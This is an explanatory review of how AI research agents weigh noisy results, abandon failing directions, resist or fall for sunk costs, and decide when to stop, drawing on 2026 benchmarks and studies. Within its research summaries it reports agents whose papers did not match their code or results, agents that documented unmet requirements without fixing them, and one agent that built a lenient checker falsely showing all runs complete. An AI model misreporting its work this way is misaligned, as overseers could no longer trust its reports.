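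The *AutoScientists* rule is weaker than it looks because it compares both new runs with the same old score. If that score comes from one ordinary run and the noise is normal, the rule would accept a useless change about a third of the time, compared with half the time if the agent kept any change that scored higher in a single run. When the old score is unluckily low, both new runs will probably beat it. More often, the agent has picked its best version from many, so the old score is luckily high and real improvements look like failures. Rerunning the current best version as well helps with both problems.

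### When a decisive comparison costs too much

The agent can look for a change with a larger effect. The number of runs needed to detect a gain falls with the square of its size, so a gain of 0.02 takes four runs per method and one of 0.03 takes two. Two full runs of each of the two methods would still use six of the invented task's eight GPU-hours, but testing a change that might gain 0.03 is a better use of scarce runs than trying to confirm a gain of 0.01.

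Shorter proxy runs can also help. Thirty-two ten-minute pilots would take 320 of the 342 minutes left after the baseline. They would settle the comparison only if the gain already appeared after ten minutes and the pilots were no noisier than full runs. They would also leave no time to train the winner. The agent could run fewer pilots and accept a less certain answer.

In a paired design, the agent runs both methods with the same seeds and compares them seed by seed. If the paired scores have correlation r, the agent needs only 1 − r times as many runs. With a correlation of 0.75, four pairs would be enough instead of 16, though these would still take 12 GPU-hours. Pairing works well when a change is small enough for the seed to affect both versions alike. Two different architectures may share nothing but the seed number, in which case pairing saves few runs.

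When the agent can't control every source of variation, it can randomise them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2021 result by Bouthillier and colleagues, who varied many sources of noise at random and averaged the results. Their method came close to an ideal procedure that controlled each source, and used about 51 times less compute.

If the agent doesn't have enough compute or time left for any of this, it should report that the question is still open. Suppose three seeds per method give an average difference of 0.008. If σ is 0.01, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.008 to 0.024. The agent can submit the higher-scoring method and still say that its experiments do not show which is better.

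### Near-repeats and bundled changes

An agent can learn how noisy its scores are by deliberately repeating a run, but agents seem to do this rarely. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on seven Kaggle competitions. Both agent systems, running on a small OpenAI model, reran unchanged code to check a result about a tenth as often as people did, though people worked without the agents' 12-hour limit. Much of what the agents did instead was close to repetition. Of the edits that OpenAI's Codex made to its ensembles (combinations of models), 78% only changed the weights of existing members. In the human records, such edits were associated with a 5.8-percentage-point lower chance that the next version would improve, while adding or changing a member was associated with a 6.4-point higher chance.

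Agents also repeat runs by accident. *AutoSFT* (2026) records an agent that fine-tuned a model for 32 rounds, nearly always by changing the proportions of the same pool of data. In round 24, it asked to reuse the data from round 9, its best round. The system instead assembled a new set that differed by only about 2%, with 599 rows missing and 698 added. Training on this set was unlikely to produce a real improvement, but the agent could have used the difference between the two rounds' scores as a rough measure of noise. Zou and colleagues classified a sample of edits by six research agents and found that some made no meaningful change to the code.

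An agent learns nothing new from a crash whose cause it has already seen. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee et al., 2026) studied AIDE on nine tabular tasks and found that 46% of the bugs it hit were repeats, because it did not pass lessons between branches of its search. A shared list of known bugs and fixes cut this to 7.8%, and the number of attempts that reached gold-medal level rose from 22 to 38 out of 90.

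Runs can also be hard to interpret when the agent changes several things at once, one of the failures that Garikaparthi and colleagues listed. Some scaffolds prevent this. AIDE's prompts call for a single small change each time the agent improves a working solution, and *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that allows one bounded change per trial and records every trial, including failures.

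Testing several changes together can take fewer runs than testing them one at a time. To test changes A and B, the agent can do one run with neither change (the baseline), one with A, one with B and one with both. It then estimates each change's effect by comparing the two runs that include it with the two that don't. Testing the changes separately would take six runs for the same precision, two each for the baseline, A and B. The four-run design assumes that the effects add up. If the agent only needs a higher score, it can put several promising changes into one run and test them separately only if the result is disappointing.

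## Recognising a failing direction and changing course

A direction is a method or hypothesis that an agent pursues over several runs. If the results are poor, the agent can adjust the method and try again or switch to a different direction. The choice depends on how promising the current direction still looks and on what else the agent could do in the time left.

### Comparing the gains still available

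The agent should estimate how much continuing could still raise the submitted score and how much the best alternative could raise it, then pick the option with the larger estimate. The estimate for the alternative must account for the resources needed to start again, such as the time to write and debug new code. Time and compute already used don't belong in the comparison, because the agent can't recover them whichever option it picks.

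Suppose the agent has 180 minutes left in the invented task. It has spent 90 minutes on the baseline, 180 on two full runs of a new method and 30 on reading and coding. Neither run beat the baseline. The agent reserves the usual 48 minutes for the final evaluation and slack, which leaves 132 minutes for further work.

A third run with different settings has a 10% chance of raising the score by 0.05. The agent also has an untested idea with a 25% chance of raising it by 0.04. This idea would take 40 minutes to write and debug and 90 to train, so it just fits. The expected gains are:

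- continuing: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005
- switching: 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.010

The agent should switch, even though the current method would gain more if it worked.

The two failed runs still matter as evidence. Suppose the agent initially gave the method a 50% chance of working, and that a working method shows a gain in half of its runs while one that doesn't work never shows a gain. The first run then had a 25% chance of success. After two failures, the chance that the method works has fallen to 20%, and the chance that a third run succeeds is 10%. Past work can also make the next step quicker. The comparison already accounts for this, since it includes 40 minutes of coding for the alternative and none for the third run.

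With 150 minutes left, the agent has 102 minutes for work. A third run of the current method still fits, but the new method would have only 62 minutes of training after the coding. If the shorter run cuts the new method's chance of success from 25% to 10%, switching is worth 0.004, so the agent should continue with the current method instead.

A full run of the new method fits only if at least 178 minutes remain. With 180 minutes left, the agent therefore can't try one more adjustment and then switch if it fails. The extra run would leave 90 minutes, 42 of them available for work, which is barely enough to write the new code. An agent can work out this last switching time early in an attempt and treat it as a deadline. The order of the two options matters much less while there is still time for both.

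### Persisting too long and giving up too soon

An agent can keep adjusting a method that is unlikely to work. Overconfident agents in *ResearchGym*, for example, kept patching the first method that ran, and *BAGEN* found that agents are slow to recognise that an attempt is failing. An agent can also drop a good idea because a weak test failed to show its value.

The more reliably a test detects working methods, the more a failure should lower the agent's confidence in the method tested. If a method has a 50% chance of working, one failure lowers that chance to 33% when the test detects working methods half the time, and to 9% when it detects them 90% of the time. In the invented task, after only one failed run, another run of the current method would still have been worth about 0.008, almost as much as switching.

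Telling an agent to persist makes it slower to leave a hopeless method, while telling it to drop failures quickly makes it reject more good methods. Better tests reduce both mistakes but use more of the budget. An agent can also make both mistakes in one attempt, by rejecting several good methods after weak tests and then spending days on whatever is left.

### Two research questions over six days

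The most detailed record of this comes from six-day attempts that Kirgis and colleagues ran on questions from two unpublished papers, both submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, each paper's authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

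One paper was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about building a detector for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about tables of data. The detector had to raise an alarm when new data made TabPFN's predictions materially less accurate, but not when the data changed harmlessly, and it had to do this without the correct answers for the new data.

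The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had $3,000 for model use and a limit of 120 hours, which the researchers later extended by 24 hours. In earlier trials, agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers barred the agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent (a helper that the main agent can start) judged that they had explored enough.

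| | Personality traits | TabPFN detector |
|---|---|---|
| How exploration went | planned 42 hours, settled on a method after 5 | rejected six approaches within 14 hours |
| Share of the $3,000 spent | just over a third | about 40% |
| Agent's own final review | below "weak accept" | "weak reject" |
| Original author's score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The personality agent planned to compare three methods. It tested one quickly, saw some basic positive results and disregarded the other two. It also aimed to show that traits trained into a model carry over to behaviour outside the training, but it dropped this claim when an early test found no effect.

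The agent then used its GPU time to confirm the negative finding on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The first automated review gave its paper 3 out of 10, so the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. One compared its method with a rival under an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. During the 24-hour extension, the agent spent nine hours on three GPUs testing a new method, which failed decisively. It logged the result and finished. This test was the closest either agent came to starting over, and it would have left little time to follow up a promising result.

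The TabPFN agent tested one detector after another and concluded that none worked. It then argued that no such detector could exist, rather than designing a better one, and committed to a paper on that negative result. Ten rounds of automated review and revision each ended in a weak reject. An experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal could work.

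This agent spent less than two and a half hours, on average, on each of its six approaches. When it rejected the last one, more than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, enough for another 17 hours on each. A restart would have taken only a small part of that time, so the argument for continuing late in an attempt did not apply. It isn't known whether any of the six would have passed a better test.

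The tests were weak mainly because both agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic examples. The TabPFN agent used real tables, but it created the changes in the data artificially and used naturally changed data only for some final checks. Both agents also started with their most ambitious hypothesis and rejected ideas after weak tests, so they ended up with their weakest. David Africa, an author of the paper on personality traits, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

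Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems the human experts later did. But it listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

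Both agents could have restarted without much difficulty by launching subagents that knew nothing of the failed approaches. They often used subagents for other work but rarely to start over. They made small changes, rerunning experiments and adding checks, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after about the first ten hours.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether the failures came from the first model or its scaffold. The new agent had the same time and money as the first. When it stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its draft before the scaffold restarted the agent.

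This agent ran out of money after about two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It began to scale up a candidate solution only after using most of its tokens, and it had enough budget left for only a couple of drafts of the paper. It did clearly better than the Opus agents in finding a dataset with naturally occurring changes, and it honestly reported a negative result. But its experiments were still too weak to support a conclusion, and the paper made no new contribution.

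The Sol agent had days left but not enough money to retest its rejected ideas, though an Opus agent could have afforded to. An agent that budgets only its time can therefore fail to notice when it no longer has the money to change course.

### How far to trust these attempts

The evidence comes from five attempts: two early trials without reasoning, the two main attempts and the repeat. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close, which they say could have influenced the design and interpretation.

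The task also required every agent to submit a paper. Once an agent's early ideas had failed, the easiest way to meet this requirement was to write up a negative result. A researcher who could submit nothing might have chosen differently. The original authors had also spent far longer on their papers and used many more GPU-hours, although the agents had to answer only one question from each paper and left part of their computing budgets unused.

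A fault in OpenClaw forced 14 resets in the TabPFN attempt and five in the other, and each reset lost some of the agent's accumulated context. The researchers doubt that the resets changed the results, because the two attempts failed in similar ways despite the large difference in resets. The attempt in Codex, which did not have the fault, ended much the same way.

The paper gives a lack of creative problem-solving as the cause, but some co-authors instead see poor reasoning or a tendency to stay locked into an early belief. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since an agent that can't think of alternatives needs better ideas, while one that is too sure of its early results needs stronger tests before it rejects anything.

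*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites ScientistTwo, a Google system that has done better and also uses Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments. Human reviewers judged its papers to be on a par with accepted conference papers, though most of the evidence comes from its developers. Its tasks also came with a program that scored each result, which makes it much easier to see that a direction is failing. In an open-ended project, the agent first has to decide what would count as failure.

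### Giving up on a target without a time limit

In the shadow evaluations, the agents had a deadline and chose their own approach, but in *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) set no deadline and fixed the research direction. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed a follow-up to each of 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They also listed the conditions for a successful follow-up, which the agents could read before starting.

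Nine agents each attempted all 15. They had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched each agent up to five times unless it judged its own work complete. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the check for honesty and accuracy, most often because the paper didn't match its code or the recorded results.

The researchers read the records of 64 submissions to find out why. They found insufficient backtracking in 34 of them, meaning the agent recognised an unmet requirement but documented the shortfall or accepted a worse solution instead of fixing it. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on part of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. After much more work, the agent acknowledged that the method missed its main target and did worse on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. It then wrote the paper around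 these results.

Some agents didn't notice the shortfall. In 58 of the 64 records, the agent accepted its own work after a check that was too lenient. A Claude Fable 5 agent left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built a checker from that same schedule. The checker showed all 41 runs as complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews.

The count of 34 is a narrower measure than failure to change direction, because the scientist had chosen the direction and the agent could change only its method, not its goal. Some of the goals may be out of reach. Lee and colleagues had no known answer to check against, because nobody had yet done the follow-up work. They also describe the sample as 64 of 105 submissions from all nine agents, but nine agents on 15 papers would make 135 submissions, so the sample may cover the newest agents poorly.

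Agents that worked longer did not produce better papers. GPT-5.6 Sol worked for a median of 2.9 hours and was among the three strongest agents, while DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours and was among the weakest. Within each agent, working time was almost unrelated to the share of conditions met. That comparison is between different papers, so harder papers might have taken longer and scored lower. Even so, the results don't support the idea that agents fail only because they stop too soon, since they also need to use the extra time to try something different.

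### Whether agents change their minds when the evidence does

To change course for a good reason, an agent must let a bad result lower its confidence. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 study in which agents rarely revised their beliefs in response to evidence and left claims untested in about half of the records examined. These findings match those of Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*.

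The study covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or training a model to predict a material's properties. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers then sampled the records in which the agent had written out its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each step a label, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief, and marked how the steps were connected. The table shows how often certain patterns appeared.

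| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| It never changed a belief | 71% |
| It stated a hypothesis but designed no test of it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after a result contradicted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The labelling seems reliable, as the model agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time on 25 records. However, an agent that successfully follows a known procedure may meet no evidence against its beliefs, so the 71% includes cases where there was nothing to revise. A better measure of stubbornness would count only records that contain a contradicting result. The share of agents that ignored a result is more worrying, because it was still 60% on tasks that depended on testing hypotheses.

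Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds alone can't solve the problem. In their statistical analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. They compared only two fairly simple scaffolds, so the result may not hold for more elaborate ones. They have better evidence from another experiment, in which they started agents partway through a task, with the first steps of an earlier successful attempt already done. One or two steps were enough to improve results on tasks with a known procedure, but on most tasks that required hypotheses or strategy, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

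Newer models can still notice a problem without acting on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents running on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 with biological data. The researchers altered the data so that it no longer supported the expected answer. The agent said that the data could not settle the question in only 35% of these cases, and in 84% of those it gave the expected answer anyway. When the researchers reversed the evidence, 61% of the answers changed to match it and 30% stayed the same. Shuffling the data without changing its meaning had almost no effect, so random changes of answer don't explain these figures. A model that recalled the original finding from its training would have had some reason to keep it, but not to present it as a result of the altered data.

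A scaffold can at least make the agent record its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which the agent assigns each hypothesis an initial probability, tests the hypothesis and updates the probability based on the result. The agent proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses for each of three research questions, some refined or merged from earlier ones. Its final verdicts depended on how it interpreted the accumulated evidence rather than on its initial probabilities. Such a record would have shown when the TabPFN agent moved from "these six signals failed" to "no signal can work". But it can't prevent a wrong update, because the agent still supplies the probabilities.

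### Whether agents fall for sunk costs

People often keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already put in. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) describes the classic demonstration, a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw. Participants played a financial executive who invested in one of a company's two divisions and later divided a further sum between them. They put the most new money into the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied the related sunk-cost effect by comparing how willing people were to invest in an unattractive project with and without earlier spending on it.

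Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the same habit. Barkett and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini a version of Staw's task, with $20 million to divide in the second round. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first investment | Division then did badly | Division then did well |
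|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

The model moved money away from the failing division, and moved slightly more when it had made the original choice, which is the opposite of what Staw found. In a separate test, the model advised an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, and it did not support the plan in any of 500 trials.

Other set-ups produced very different results. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. The 99.2% figure may be unreliable because the paper's numbers conflict. The paper gives the average share of money for one division as 0.992 among equals and 0.462 when one copy only advised, the same figures as the escalation rates. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average share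 should be about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487.

In the last test, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades and whose stock options depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce and paying a child's college fees. The model gave the division 69% of the money on average. This is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because the stock options are a reason to favour the division regardless of past spending. The researchers also compared the result with an even split rather than with results from the same story without these pressures.

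In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B. The experiment used textbook and invented scenarios, gave the model different personalities, and varied whether it was told which effect was under study. In every condition, mentioning an earlier investment changed the share of decisions to continue by less than two percentage points, compared with about 35 points in humans.

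*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. The tests used Arkes and Blumer's original task and a reworded version. Although all 2,000 of Jev's responses were against investing, mentioning past spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original task, and from 0% to about 9% in the reworded one. This shift didn't change the decision here, but it could if the options were nearly equal.

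Earlier studies also disagree. According to Imperatrice and colleagues, a 2025 study by He and Liu found little sensitivity to sunk costs, while a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues found effects whose strength and direction varied between models and conditions. Together, these results suggest that a model deciding alone, given the facts, usually ignores past spending. They don't rule out a sunk-cost effect in other circumstances.

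### Why short questions may not predict long attempts

In these tests, the model is usually told how promising the project is. Bose tells it in the prompt that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping makes better use of money. An agent in a long attempt has to estimate this for itself. If it thinks a third run has a 30% chance of success when the true figure is 10%, it will continue for too long even if it applies the right decision rule. This would look like a sunk-cost error from outside, but reminding the agent to ignore past spending wouldn't correct it.

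A short test also presents a single, obvious choice to continue or stop, while a research agent makes many small choices. A ten-minute fix seems minor compared with a switch that takes 130 minutes, so the agent could choose another fix twelve times in a row without ever weighing the two hours in total against switching.

Past work can also influence the agent through its context, which after several hours is full of code, notes and results about the current method. These may make further adjustments easier to think of than new approaches. The existing code also makes continuing faster, which is a legitimate reason to continue. A question of a few paragraphs includes neither the accumulated context nor the working code.

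Models may also do well on a familiar test without learning the principle behind it. Imperatrice and colleagues also asked Jev whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the well-known version correctly in all 500 responses and a reworded version incorrectly in all 500. Jev still refused to invest when the researchers reworded the sunk-cost task, but they tested only one rewording.

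Sunk costs are also a poor explanation for the main mistake in the shadow evaluations. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, when they had used little time or compute on anything. They then worked on their negative results for days, which could reflect a sunk-cost effect but could also come from the requirement to submit a paper, a shortage of ideas or too much trust in the early tests.

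An agent can guard against several of these problems by asking a subagent for a fresh opinion. It gives the subagent the results so far, the strength of each test, the available code and the time left, but not the history of the work. The subagent then estimates the chance of success and the likely gain for each direction, including those the agent has rejected. If its estimates differ sharply from the agent's own, the agent should find out why before launching another run. To test for a sunk-cost effect, a researcher could give a second subagent the same information plus the hours already spent on each direction, and see whether the two subagents favour different directions.

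## Deciding when to stop and submit

Once an agent has a valid result, it can submit it or keep working. It should keep working only if the best next step, whether another run of the current method or the start of a new direction, is worth the compute and time it would take. An agent submits prematurely if it stops while such a step remains, but continuing once none remains wastes resources and can replace a good result with a worse one.

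### A rule for repeated tries

Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) works out when to stop searching. It is the source of the Pandora's Box puzzle that Ding and colleagues gave to a small model. In the simplest case, each try deducts the same number of points, c, from the searcher's final result and produces a score X that doesn't depend on the other tries. The searcher knows how likely each score is and keeps the best score found.

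Let x be the best score so far. Another try improves on it by X − x if X is higher, and by nothing otherwise, so it is worth its cost if

E[max(X − x, 0)] > c.

The expected improvement shrinks as x rises. At some score z, it exactly equals the cost:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

The searcher should keep trying until the best score so far, x, reaches the threshold z. It needs to consider only the next try, because the best score never falls, so if the next try isn't worth making now, no later one will be.

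Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A try beats z with probability 1 − z, and those that do beat it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The equation becomes (1 − z)²/2 = c, where c is the score deducted for each try. If c is 0.02, z is 0.8. An agent that stops at its first score above 0.8 makes five tries on average and finishes with an average score of 0.9, or 0.8 after the deductions. If c is 0.005, z rises to 0.9 and the agent makes ten tries on average. If c is 0, z is 1, the highest possible score, so the agent should use all its time.

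A deadline doesn't change z, because the next try is worth as much as before. With fewer tries left, though, the agent is more likely to run out of time before reaching z.

When the options differ, each has its own z. The agent should try the option with the highest z first, and stop when its best score is at least as high as the z of every untried option. For an option that reaches a score v with probability p and otherwise adds nothing, z = v − c/p.

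Suppose the agent in the invented task has a score of 0.72, and a full run costs 0.0045, as it did at the GPU prices in the first section. One idea has a 50% chance of reaching 0.76, so its z is 0.751. A second has a 20% chance of reaching 0.80, so its z is 0.778. The agent should try the second idea first, because if it works, the agent can stop and save the cost of the other run. If there is time for only one run, the agent should choose the first idea, which has the larger expected gain from a single run (0.020 against 0.016).

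The rule can also mislead an agent that considers only one kind of next step. In the earlier worked case, untested ideas finished at 0.71 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the agent had 152 minutes left. If a full run must gain at least 0.0045 on average to be worthwhile, z is about 0.718. The agent already has 0.72, which is above z, so a full run of one untested idea isn't worthwhile. But six pilots followed by a full run of the best one would need to gain only 0.0075 and would gain about 0.010, so the agent should continue.

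Real research tasks violate several of Weitzman's assumptions. The agent has to guess how likely each score is, its tries build on one another, and its scores are noisy. A run of small gains may mean that the whole task has little room left for improvement, or only that the current direction does. Before stopping, the agent should estimate the value of trying its best untested direction as well as the value of its next adjustment to the current one.

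### Protecting a valid submission

An agent should use its remaining time only if it can't lose the result it already has. It should save a valid submission as soon as the baseline works and load the saved copy with the official evaluation script. It should write each new candidate to a separate location and replace the submission only after the candidate passes the same check.

An attempt in *PostTrainBench* shows how long an agent can go without such a copy. Rank and colleagues allowed ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model for a particular test. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 launched a training run that timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. It then trained on about a tenth of the data and reached 28.7% on a coding test. It trained once more and reached 37.3%, finishing after nine hours and 20 minutes. A short run at the start would have given it something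 to submit during those first six hours, and the last run shows that an agent can still improve its score late in an attempt.

In the invented task, the agent can start its last full run as late as minute 342 if it keeps its usual reserve. After that, it can use free time for shorter jobs, such as continuing a promising run from a checkpoint or combining models already trained.

### Agents that stop with hours left

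Many other agents in *PostTrainBench* used far less time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after 53 minutes on average at its medium reasoning setting and after an hour and 39 minutes at its high setting. It scored higher at the high setting (17.8% against 13.8%). Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped it because agents often stopped well before ten hours.

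Among agents using the same scaffold, longer attempts tended to score higher, but the models that worked longer may simply have been stronger. In tests that varied the time limit for individual models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours, while Opus 4.5 levelled off at about five. GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked about 86 minutes longer at its high reasoning setting than at medium but scored lower (17.2% versus 19.7%). However, its scores varied between attempts by about as much as this difference.

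In April 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard added entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which someone prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped before the deadline. In the conference talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) described doing the same for an agent in Claude Code that was trying to break a training record. Every nine or ten hours, the agent stopped and said it could not improve on the record, and he told it to explore a new direction. Because he had no way to monitor it, the agent sat idle for about a third of the time. An agent in Codex was almost never idle.

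### How the stated limit affects the work

These examples don't show how much an agent loses by stopping early. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving the same agents different time limits. Its 26 engineering tasks include speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and post-training a language model, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents can test their work on cases supplied with the task, but the final score comes from hidden cases. A score of 0 matches the starting solution and 100 matches an estimated ceiling. There is no pass mark, so the agent must decide when to stop.

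Six models attempted every task four times at each of seven shorter time limits, from 1/128 to 1/2 of the full limit. The researchers compared these with eight attempts at the full limit. The table shows the average scores at some of the limits. The last column shows the average share of the limit that each model used, from its lowest to its highest across all eight limits. Shares can exceed 100% because the software checked the time only between the agent's turns.

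| Model | 1/128 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full | Share of limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 82–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 95–106% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 60–75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 95–106% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 74–103% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 56–94% |

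Every model scored higher with more time, but the ranking changed. Astra led Fable at every time limit up to an eighth of the full one, but Fable led by ten points at the full limit. Going from half the limit to the full limit added about 11 points for Fable and 10 for Opus, compared with 6 for Astra and 4 for Sol.

The two GPT models worked almost to the end of every time limit and often ran commands in the background. The two Claude models started fewer background jobs, and at the longer limits they spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. Both Claude models stopped after using a similar share of the limit whether they had minutes or hours, which suggests they planned around the limit more than around the remaining work.

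A further experiment tested this for Opus 5.5. With a stated limit of eight hours instead of four, the model scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points higher on the storm-surge forecasting task (3.6 to 10.5). It finished within four hours in 38 of its 48 eight-hour attempts on the aircraft task and in 40 of 48 on the storm-surge task. No attempt in either group reached its limit.

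The longer limit still led Opus to do more work. On storm surges, it worked for 3.4 hours on average instead of 2.3. On the aircraft task, half of its attempts under the four-hour limit ended within 1.1 hours, while those under the eight-hour limit lasted 2.5 hours on average. When the researchers raised the aircraft limit to 16 hours, Opus worked for 8.9 hours and gained another 10.8 points. That estimate is uncertain (2.1 to 19.3), and the eight-hour attempts used for comparison took place three days earlier. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft task under both the four-hour and eight-hour limits, and its scores were almost the same.

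Cole and colleagues read the records of 720 attempts by Opus to find out why it stopped. On four of the five tasks, it checked the deadline in its first or second step and stopped when it judged there wasn't time for another change and a full check. On the aircraft task, which allowed 12 test flights, it usually stopped because it had used them all. It submitted 15 to 20 minutes after the last flight, often with hours left. A longer time limit made it spread the flights out and do more work between them. An agent on a research task could do the same with a limited number of scored evaluations.

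Agents would generally lose less by stopping early than they do on these tasks. The researchers rejected tasks on which agents already came close to the ceiling, which left those with plenty of room for improvement. Only six of the 26 tasks involve machine learning.

### One full-length attempt or two shorter ones

Cole and colleagues also tested whether two shorter attempts could make up for the lost time. On five tasks, they compared one attempt at the full time limit with two attempts at half the limit, from which the model submitted the one that scored higher on the supplied cases. They ran this comparison 48 times per task for both Opus 5.5 and Sol, for a total of 1,440 attempts.

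| Task | Lead of one full-length attempt, in points |
|---|---|
| Training a model to handle longer texts | 12.7 |
| Designing an aircraft | 8.1 |
| Designing concrete buildings | 7.0 |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | 0.6 |
| Arranging a program's code in memory | 0.1 |
| Average | 5.7 |

A single half-length attempt scored 9.7 points below a full-length one on average. When the agents made two half-length attempts and chose between them, they recovered 4.0 of those points. Even if they had always picked the better attempt, they would have scored 3.4 points below a full-length one.

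In the earlier 24-hour comparison, the shorter attempts lost mainly because the agent chose poorly which one to submit, but in this test they produced worse work. The longer attempts had their largest lead on the only one of the five tasks that involved training a language model. The test only tried splitting each task's own limit into two attempts, so more or shorter attempts might do better on other tasks.

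### When extra work makes the result worse

Gains also shrink within a long attempt. On the concrete and code-layout tasks, the hidden score rose by about nine points in the second quarter of a full-length attempt and by about two in the last quarter. Two more points may be worth having if the agent has no other use for the time, but it also has to avoid losing its earlier gains.

Cole and colleagues gave 192 finished solutions to new agents running on the same models. The new agents had one more hour and could not see the earlier history, and the study measured how much the scores rose or fell. The average gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Sol gained 2.5 points on the concrete task and 2.9 on code layout, while Opus gained 1.8 on concrete but lost 5.1 on code layout.

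In a second version, the researchers told the agents to compare each change with the current solution and to resubmit the original if nothing scored better. The agents left the solution unchanged in 18% of attempts, up from 3%, but the average hidden score did not improve. Across both versions, 92 attempts ended with a worse solution than they started with. In 80 of these, the score on the supplied cases stayed about the same or rose, so the agent had no warning that the solution was worse.

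Saving the earlier solution therefore keeps an agent from losing it, but the agent may still replace it with one that only looks better. Most of the agents' choices were sound. When the researchers graded every version an agent submitted during an attempt, the last scored less than two points below the best on average. The gap was largest on the aircraft task, where some agents kept working past their best design. An agent could limit this risk by reserving some validation data that it doesn't use while making changes, and replacing its submission only if the new version also scores better on that data. This works only if the reserved data resembles the hidden test.

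### Good results in under half the time

An agent can also stop early and still do well. In *RSIBench-Infra*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents eight hours to speed up the software that trains and runs large models. Each of the 20 tasks used up to 32 processors, and a speed-up counted only if the output passed a quality check.

| Model | Average time used | Tasks sped up by more than 10% | Median speed-up |
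|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 h 25 min | 8 of 10 | 1.34 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 h 36 min | 16 of 20 | 1.33 times |
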